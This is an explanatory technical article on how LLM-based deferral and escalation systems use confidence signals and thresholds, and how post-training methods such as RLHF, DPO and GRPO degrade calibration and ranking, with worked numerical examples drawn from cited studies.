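# How Post-Training Changes Model Confidence, and What Deferral and Escalation Systems Lose

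## How a system decides when to pass a case on

In deferral, an automated system acts on the cases it is likely to get right and hands the rest to a person or a stronger system. The formal theory of deferral dates from the 1950s. Deferral is now used in many applications of large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A deferral system depends on a confidence signal, any number that estimates whether an answer is right.

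The signal comes from the model, so it can change whenever the model's training changes. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and solve problems that a program can check. Post-training usually improves the answers, but it can also change the signal while the deferral system keeps a threshold set for an earlier model.

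### One case, from answer to action

Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claim files and determine whether the policy covered the date of the damage. For one file, the model answers "yes". The system compares a confidence signal for that answer, say 0.91, with a threshold, say 0.95. Because the signal is below the threshold, the file goes to a claims handler. If the signal had been 0.97, the insurer would have paid the claim without human review.

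Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that the insurer has two options without a gate of this kind. It can act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or have its handlers review every answer, which limits it to as many files as they can read.

Selective prediction means acting only on answers whose confidence passes a threshold. The simplest systems just withhold the other answers. In human triage, those cases go to a review queue, and in a cascade they go to a more expensive model. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model that handles the many easy inputs and a deferral rule that sends the few hard ones to a large model. Escalation means deferral to a stronger model or a more qualified person. A router picks a model from the question alone, before any model has answered.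 *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) notes that a router avoids the cost of running the small model on questions it sends to the large one, while a cascade always incurs it.

### Chow's rule

The threshold follows from costs. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs the insurer 100, a review costs 5, and acting on a right answer costs nothing. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. Acting then costs (1 − p) × 100 on average, and a review costs 5 whatever p is. Acting is at least as cheap when

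(1 − p) × 100 ≤ 5, that is, when p ≥ 0.95.

At p = 0.97, acting costs 3 on average, which is 2 less than a review. At p = 0.91, it costs 9, which is more than a review, so the system should pass the case on. The threshold for acting is 1 − (review cost / error cost). This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who described the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the result to a 1957 paper by Chow.

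The same rule can be used to score an exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and with the insurer's 0.95 it is 19. The insurer's costs above give the same ratio. Acting on a right answer saves the 5 for a review, acting on a wrong one costs 95 more than a review, and 95 ÷ 5 = 19.

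The calculation assumes that a review always ends in the right decision. If handlers get 2% of files wrong, a review costs 5 plus 2 in expected errors, and the threshold drops to 0.93. In a cascade, the fallback is a model that also makes errors, so the chance that the small model is wrong differs from the chance that escalating will help.

Many organisations cannot put a price on an error. Some set a ceiling on the error rate instead, and others have a fixed number of reviewers. Two quantities describe these situations. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without deferral, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage under a limit on selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a required coverage. They proved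 that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a case when its expected loss lies below a cutoff and defers it above. Only the position of the cutoff differs. (Cases exactly at the cutoff may need a coin toss.)

Chow's rule needs the true value of p, and a deployed system has only an estimate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, warns against applying the rule directly to estimated scores. It is safer to choose the threshold from measured results on labelled cases. The estimate does not have to be exact, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The score has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold, and ordering the cases accurately is often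 enough to do that.

A single threshold also relies on a score meaning the same thing for every kind of case. If a score of 0.95 is accurate for house claims but too high for car claims, the insurer needs two thresholds and more labelled files to set them.

### Where the confidence signal comes from

The signals differ in the access they require and in what they add to the cost of each answer.

| Signal | What the system needs | Extra cost per answer |
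|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities from the model or its provider | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or one short call |
| Model as judge | Text only | One more call |
| Sample agreement | Text only | Several full answers in place of one |
| Trained probe | The model's internal states, plus graded answers for training | Almost none once trained |
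| Text classifier | Text, plus graded answers for training | One pass through a small model |

**Token probability.** A language model computes a probability for each token it writes. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, which engineers usually calculate by adding logarithms. Gupta and colleagues showed that this sum depends on length. Five tokens at 0.90 each give a product of 0.59, and twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, so a threshold on the product tends to defer long answers regardless of quality. Averaging the logarithms can overcorrect and defer short answers. Averaging can also obscure a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens have probability 0.99 and the token with the date has 0.30, the average is equivalent to 0.93 per token. Gupta and colleagues tried quantiles of the token probabilities, including the lowest value, and found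 that no fixed quantile worked across all datasets.

**Stated confidence** is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. Papers call this verbalized confidence. It works through any text interface and takes a single pass, which is why Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, chose it for small models that run on local machines. The confidence a model reports depends heavily on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. In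 the third format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so by Chow's rule a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Two related methods have the model assess an answer after writing it. P(True), which *NoisyCoconut* (2026) credits to Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. In the other method, a model used as a judge writes a score for the answer in a separate call.

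To measure **sample agreement**, the system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the answers agree in meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris all belong to one group. If seven answers out of ten fall in the largest group, the confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy, a version that uses all the groups, adds up −q log q, where q is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all answers agree and grows as they scatter. Groups of seven, two and one give 0.80. Pishehvar and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of samples to scale the result from 0 to 1 (here 0.35). A model that makes the same mistake ten times gets full agreement, and the system must generate all the samples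 for every question, including those it never defers.

**A trained probe** is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network as it processes text, and predicts whether the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch built a probe with 2,305 parameters that reads the state at the last token of the answer. A probe needs access to the network's internals and graded answers to train on; they used about 75,000. For closed models, they instead trained classifiers on the text of the context, question and answer.

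Any of these signals can catch ambiguous cases but miss cases unlike anything in the training data, a distinction drawn by Hendrickx and colleagues. A pipeline that receives unusual inputs may therefore need a separate check on the input itself.

### Three properties of a usable signal

A signal is calibrated when its values match observed frequencies. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a signal is from being calibrated, so lower is better. With answers grouped into bins by confidence, ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

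Ranking is how well confidence scores place right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The signal also has to take enough distinct values. A threshold can only separate answers whose scores differ.

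Ten answers are enough to show how these measures work. Seven are right and three are wrong, and three different signals score them.

| Answer | Right? | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3 | no | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 4 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 5 | yes | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
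| 7 | no | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 8 | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 9 | yes | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 10 | no | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With signal A and a threshold of 0.85, the system accepts answers 1 to 5, so coverage is 50%. One of the five is wrong, so selective risk is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves two answers, both right, so coverage falls to 20% and selective risk to zero. A threshold of 0.80 accepts six answers with one error, which gives higher coverage (60%) and lower risk (17%) than 0.85. A stricter threshold does not always give a lower error rate, and small samples produce exceptions like this one.

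The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses it as the full performance profile of a system that can abstain. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. For signal A, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, ending at 3/10 when the system accepts every case, and their average is 0.20.

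To compute ECE, we group the answers into confidence bins of width 0.2. The top bin holds answers 1 to 5, which have average confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.12. Answers 6 to 8 have average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.67, a gap of 0.083. Answers 9 and 10 have average confidence 0.575 and accuracy 0.50, a gap of 0.075. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.10.

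To calculate AUROC, we pair each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Two right answers outscore answer 3, five outscore answer 7, and all seven outscore answer 10. The right answer has the higher score in 14 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Signal B gives every answer 0.70, the accuracy of the set. It has a perfect ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.50. Because every score is the same, the system can only accept all ten answers or none. A calibrated signal can also be weak when its scores vary. Suppose a signal gave 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.6 to the other five, three of them right. Its ECE would again be zero and its AUROC would be 0.62, but the strictest threshold that accepts any answers would accept five, one of them wrong.

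Signal C's scores are far too high. They average 0.945 against an accuracy of 0.70, for an ECE of 0.245. But every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.93 accepts only the seven right answers. An operator who read the scores as probabilities might set the threshold at 0.90, expecting at most 10% errors. That would accept all ten answers, and 30% of them would be wrong. When a signal ranks answers well but is badly calibrated, the operator has to use graded cases to set the threshold.

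Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. The two faults also differ in how easily an engineer can repair them. Recalibration passes each score through a function fitted on graded answers. Shen proved that a strictly increasing function leaves the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC unchanged, because every set of answers above a cutoff on the new scale was already the set above some cutoff on the old one. Recalibration can therefore correct signal C but cannot improve signal B. Some methods also lose information. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression, which fits a step function, merged an average of 20 confidence levels into 5, leaving fewer possible cutoffs.

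AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so comparing two models by AURC requires some care. Signal C ranks perfectly but still has an AURC of 0.06, because accepting all ten answers means accepting three errors. A more accurate model can therefore have a better AURC than another model even if it ranks its answers worse.

### The same contrast in measured systems

Alves and Vermeersch scored 10,705 answers from one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which was right 81% of the time. For each signal, they looked for the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the accepted ones 95% accurate.

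| Signal | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

Ranking the signals by calibration nearly reverses their ranking by usefulness. Stated confidence took only 8 distinct values over the whole set and the judge only 13, so there were few places to put a threshold. The difference between AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.80 corresponds to a fourfold difference in coverage, because a strict target depends only on the highest-scoring answers. Token probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 only when averaged over the tokens of the short answer. It fell to 0.64 when averaged over the full output, including formatting and explanation.

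These figures come from a narrow test. About 98% of the questions were reading comprehension with the answer in the passage, and the judge was the same small model. On six datasets not used in training, the probe's coverage at the 95% target fell to 20.7%, and no other signal exceeded 0.4%.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on other models and tasks, in a comparison that included sample agreement. On the 842 questions for which they had all the signals, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and sample agreement had 0.070. Resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence, was 0.064 for sample agreement, 0.052 for a probe and 0.032 for stated confidence. The models were right on 28% of these questions. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50, so a threshold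 of 0.95 would have deferred every question in those nine.

Sample agreement required about ten times as much inference. This evidence doesn't settle whether it beats a good probe, because Alves and Vermeersch did not include sampling methods, and Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict disagreement among samples rather than correctness.

### The training stages

**Pretraining** trains a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is large when the model confidently predicts a different token. The result is a base model.

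**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues training with the same loss on a smaller set of example answers, often written by people or another model. It teaches the model the format and manner of an assistant.

**Preference tuning** uses comparisons in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model that predicts these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

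**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, the common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Luo and colleagues describe. If six answers out of eight are right, each right answer scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

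A released chat model has usually been through SFT and preference tuning, and often RLVR as well, so comparing it with its base model measures the combined effect of these stages. In pretraining and SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a reference text. The DPO loss depends on how the model's probabilities for two answers compare. In RLVR, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was a lucky guess or the answer the model would give every time.

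## Why pretraining gives usable confidence and later training can remove it

Pretraining favours accurate probabilities because its loss depends on the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions, giving its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 each time, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. A probability of 0.6 would give a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible for a fixed probability, and 0.99 would give 1.85. Reducing this loss therefore moves the probability toward the observed frequency. Preference tuning and RLVR optimise other quantities, and the probabilities that do best on those can be far from the observed frequencies.

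### From tokens to meanings

That calculation is enough for a multiple-choice question, where one token is the whole answer. The answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, and the loss contains no term for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in three steps why base models might be calibrated over meanings anyway.

Suppose that, on a set of questions, the wordings of a model's most likely answer have a combined probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each of those wordings by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the 0.7 to 0.6 and reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss.

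The second step is the assumption that pretraining finds any improvement the network can easily learn. Earlier work proved a weaker version of this assumption.

The third step is to identify which adjustments are easy for the model to make. A model writes one token at a time, so to answer "Paris" less often, it has to change the probability of the answer's first token before there is any answer to inspect. It can do this if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among meanings, even if it can't predict which meaning is right. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment under that condition, but they did not prove that training would find it.

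*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simpler argument for a weaker kind of calibration. It takes all the texts that a model gives more than some fixed probability and compares their total probability under the model with their share of real text. If the two differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would reduce the loss. The argument covers only one cutoff, whereas a low ECE requires agreement at every level of confidence.

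A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. The same paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When asked three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A deferral system can catch errors like these by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree.

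### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions from this theory:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated over meanings.
- Preference tuning and RLVR can break this calibration, because they do not use the next-token loss. SFT does use it, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same damage there.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it even in a base model, because the model often cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

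More than 650 evaluations tested the predictions on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. The confidence signal was the agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The clearest comparison is between versions of Mistral-7B from different training stages. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

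Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often led the others by only a modest margin. A threshold on sample agreement would therefore send many right answers to reviewers. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. The direction of the error can therefore change with the task, even when the training and the signal stay the same.

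To test the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would divide among different meanings. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated, as the theory implies.

The theory covers sample agreement on questions similar to the training data, but not stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions on datasets of common misconceptions, where the training text favours wrong answers. The theory also assumes that training stops before the loss on new data starts to rise. Engineers often train image classifiers past that point to gain accuracy, and Nakkiran and colleagues say this is why some of those classifiers are badly overconfident. SFT that repeats a small set of examples many times could cause the same problem.

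### Preference tuning and the sharpening formula

The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution over answers has moved. Training maximises the average reward minus this penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of a known result, that exactly one distribution is optimal:

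new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores the first answer higher by 1, and β is 0.25. The odds of the first answer start at 1.5 to 1. The formula multiplies them by e⁴, or 54.6, which gives about 82 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so the first answer gets 0.988 even when it is wrong. If the first answer is right on 60% of such questions, the starting model was calibrated on them and the trained model is overconfident.

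A reward gap of 1 is a fairly weak preference. Under the usual loss for reward models, which *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out, it means a predicted 73% chance that people choose the first answer. With β at 1, the odds would grow by a factor of 2.7, which matches 73 to 27, and the new probability would be 0.80. With β at 0.25, the same preference would multiply the odds by 2.7 four times.

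Sharpening alone doesn't necessarily damage ranking. If every question had two answers and the same reward gap, all the odds would grow by the same factor. The questions would keep their order, and recalibration could restore the scale. But reward gaps vary with tone, length and other qualities that may have little to do with truth. Suppose a second question's answers start at 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores the first only 0.2 higher. The formula raises that answer to 0.95, which now ranks it below the 0.6 answer, even though it started well ahead.

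Sample agreement also loses detail. When the model's top answer has probability 0.6, ten samples all match less than 1% of the time. At 0.988, they all match 89% of the time, so most questions of this kind get the maximum agreement score and no threshold can separate them.

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Its loss for a pair of answers is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is β times how much the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown since training began. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Because the loss never reaches zero, every further pass over the pair widens the margin, though by less each time.

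Disagreement between raters would stop this growth. If 73% of the labels for a pair favoured the first answer, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, which gives the same 0.988 as before. If each pair is labelled only once, there is no such stopping point, and the margin keeps growing until training ends or updates from similar pairs offset the growth. The DPO loss is a log loss, like the one in pretraining, but it scores predictions of which answer a rater will choose. A model can therefore predict raters' choices accurately while its answer probabilities are poorly calibrated as estimates of whether the answers are true.

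### Reward models and stated confidence

The sharpening formula also applies to a confidence number that the model writes after its answer. If the reward model scores an answer higher with "9 out of 10" than with "5 out of 10", tuning makes the 9 more likely. To test whether reward models give higher scores to responses that state higher confidence, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added an instruction explaining a 0-to-10 confidence scale. They then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each response.

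When the two responses were identical except for the number, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher number, whether the responses were good or bad. When the better response had the low number and the worse response had the high one, the models picked the worse response much more often than they did without numbers. One of the two models in the main comparison was built for RLHF, and the other was a DPO-tuned model used as a reward model.

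The experiment tested numerical confidence scores, so it doesn't show that reward models also favour confident wording. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so reward models have few examples from which to learn when a high one is appropriate. They also retrained reward models to favour low confidence scores on bad responses, and the language models tuned with them had lower calibration error. This is evidence that reward models' bias towards high scores is a cause of overconfidence, not just correlated with it.

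### The incentive to guess

RLVR takes human preferences out of the reward, but its right-or-wrong check favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

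In GRPO, this incentive works through the group scores, where an abstention can never score higher than a wrong answer. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a hard question. Four say "I don't know", three are wrong guesses and one is a right guess. The right guess scores +2.65 and each of the other seven scores −0.38. The four guesses average +0.38 and the four abstentions average −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely.

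The check also ignores stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model adds "5% sure" or "100% sure". Any change in the stated number is a side effect, unless the developer adds a reward for stated confidence.

Benchmarks can create the same incentive even when the training loss doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scoring guide that may rate an abstention below a response containing errors. Suppose a test has 100 questions. One model answers the 70 it knows, abstains on the rest, and scores 70. Another answers the same 70, guesses on the other 30, and gets 3 of those right, so it scores 73 with 27 errors. A developer who chooses between versions by benchmark score will pick the second. If the test deducted 9 points for each error,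 the second model would score −170 and the first would still score 70.

This argument from incentives is about what models write. A model that never abstains may still assign lower token probabilities to its guesses than to answers it has learned. A deferral system can use that difference, but it can no longer rely on "I don't know" as a warning.

### Does a right-or-wrong reward force collapse?

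In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR. They state in Proposition 4.1 that, without a term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof treats training as a linear programme that maximises the total probability of correct responses, with all probabilities summing to 1. Some corner of the set of possible solutions always reaches the maximum, and each corner puts all the probability on one response.

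Other points can reach the maximum too. If two responses are correct, a model that writes each half the time earns an average reward of 1, the same as a model that always writes the first. The proof therefore shows that a model can maximize reward by collapsing onto one response, but not that it must. Dymetman notes that every distribution over correct responses earns the same reward, so reward alone doesn't favor any of them.

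A KL penalty works against collapse because it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct responses. The sharpening formula multiplies each of these probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. In Dymetman's example, a base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three correct responses and 0.25 to each of two wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the correct responses approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which is the base model's distribution with the wrong responses removed and the rest rescaled.

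A real network may be unable to match that optimum, and Dymetman argues that a small β then favours collapse. In the example, one imperfect model is right 93% of the time and divides probability among correct responses in the same proportions as the base model. Another is right 98% of the time but puts a probability of 0.88 on a single response. When β is below about 0.06, the second model scores better on the training objective, because its gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for lost variety. The example shows how collapse could happen, but not how often it happens in large models. Some developers remove the penalty, leaving only a reward that is the same for every correct response.

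The training process can then decide the outcome. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner that maximises expected reward without a KL penalty. For two correct responses with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their equation reduces to

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − accuracy)

The likelier of two correct responses gains on the other because the learner samples and reinforces it more often. Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting collapse as inevitable and exponential. With equal rewards, however, the effect weakens as accuracy rises. If two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and one wrong response has the remaining 0.50, solving the equations numerically gives the correct responses about 0.62 and 0.28 at 90% accuracy, and 0.82 and 0.17 at 99%. Going from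 90% to 99% takes several times as long as reaching 90%, so the degree of collapse depends on when training stops.

Experiments support the general pattern. Sinha and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO on a grid with four equally good targets, and it put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for variety. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for writing one exact film quotation. With a reward this sparse, training can strengthen only what a model already writes. A model that began with a 3.5% chance of writing the quotation made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it, but a smaller model that began at 0.5% never learned it.

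### What collapse does to each signal

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates two changes that both reduce the variety of a model's responses. When probability moves from wrong responses to right ones, the model is learning. The paper uses "collapse" only for narrowing among right responses. It measures collapse with the effective number of solutions, which is the exponential of the entropy among right responses. Four equally likely methods count as 4, but if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, they count as about 1.2.

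When later training makes a model favor one of several correct ways to write a solution, it affects token probability most directly. The probability of the whole response rises even if accuracy stays the same, so a threshold set before that training accepts more cases. Agreement among sampled answers ignores wording, so it changes less on questions with a single right answer.

Confident wrong answers are the main danger for a deferral system, and the collapse argument alone doesn't explain them, because the reward never favours a wrong response. Ma and colleagues add an explanation based on generalisation. A model's probabilities change smoothly as the input changes, but the right answer can change abruptly. For example, a model trained to near certainty on standard insurance policies may stay nearly certain of its usual answer when one unusual exclusion makes that answer wrong. The explanation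 is plausible, but they only sketch it, and it doesn't predict how often such errors occur.

### Bias from the GRPO algorithm

The choice of algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when a model states the true probability. But GRPO pushed the stated probabilities toward 0 or 1 because it divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group.

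Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and half the responses in a group state 0.8 while the other half state 0.9. The reward for stating 0.9 is 0.12 higher than for stating 0.8 when the outcome is yes and 0.69 lower when it is no, which makes it 0.04 lower on average. Dividing the group's rewards by their standard deviation changes both gaps to 2. Because yes is four times as common as no, the reward for stating 0.9 is then 1.2 higher on average.

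In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, the GRPO model ended up stating the lowest or highest available probability, 0.01 or 0.99, for every kind. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Ranking was also worse, with an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.82. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, do not use this division, and both produced well-calibrated models.

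## Testing the confidence of a preference-tuned model

If preference tuning sharpens answer probabilities whether or not the answers are correct, a tuned model should be more confident than its base model without being more accurate. Researchers test this by giving both models the same questions and comparing each model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Early comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported one of the first such tests. Its large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A version trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature adjustment largely corrected it. The adjustment divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. A single constant can work this well only if tuning made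 the probabilities for most answers more extreme by a similar factor.

The best-known comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), uses part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI grouped each question's four options by the probability GPT-4 gave them, then checked how often the options in each group were right. The base model's probabilities generally matched these frequencies, but post-training made the match significantly worse. Lower ability is unlikely to explain the change, because the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave them. The comparison covers calibration but not ranking, and it doesn't separate the stages of post-training.

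The same score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in two successive models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. A system that acted on answers with that score would have made errors in 7% of cases with GPT-4 and 45% with GPT-3.5.

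*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) looked for a better confidence signal in RLHF-trained models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat. GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after temperature scaling, and the result for GPT-3.5 was similar. Many developers took this as a reason to ask models to state their confidence. But the paper also notes that ECE does not measure at all how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence separated them poorly in Alves and Vermeersch's test.

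### What happens to a fixed threshold

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how post-training changes the answers that pass a confidence threshold of 0.95. It compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruct versions, the post-trained models released by the same developers. The 22,267 questions came from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and TriviaQA. Each model gave its most likely answer, and its confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. A program graded the answers against lists of accepted names. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

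The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The instruct models gave between 560 and 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many, depending on the pair. In one of those answers, the instruct version of Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992.

These ratios combine two changes. More answers pass the threshold, and a larger share of those that pass are wrong. Huang and colleagues report how many right and wrong answers fall on each side of the threshold, which is enough to calculate coverage and selective risk separately.

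| Model | Coverage, base | Coverage, instruct | Selective risk, base | Selective risk, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.1% | 24.7% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 31.1% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 25.1% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
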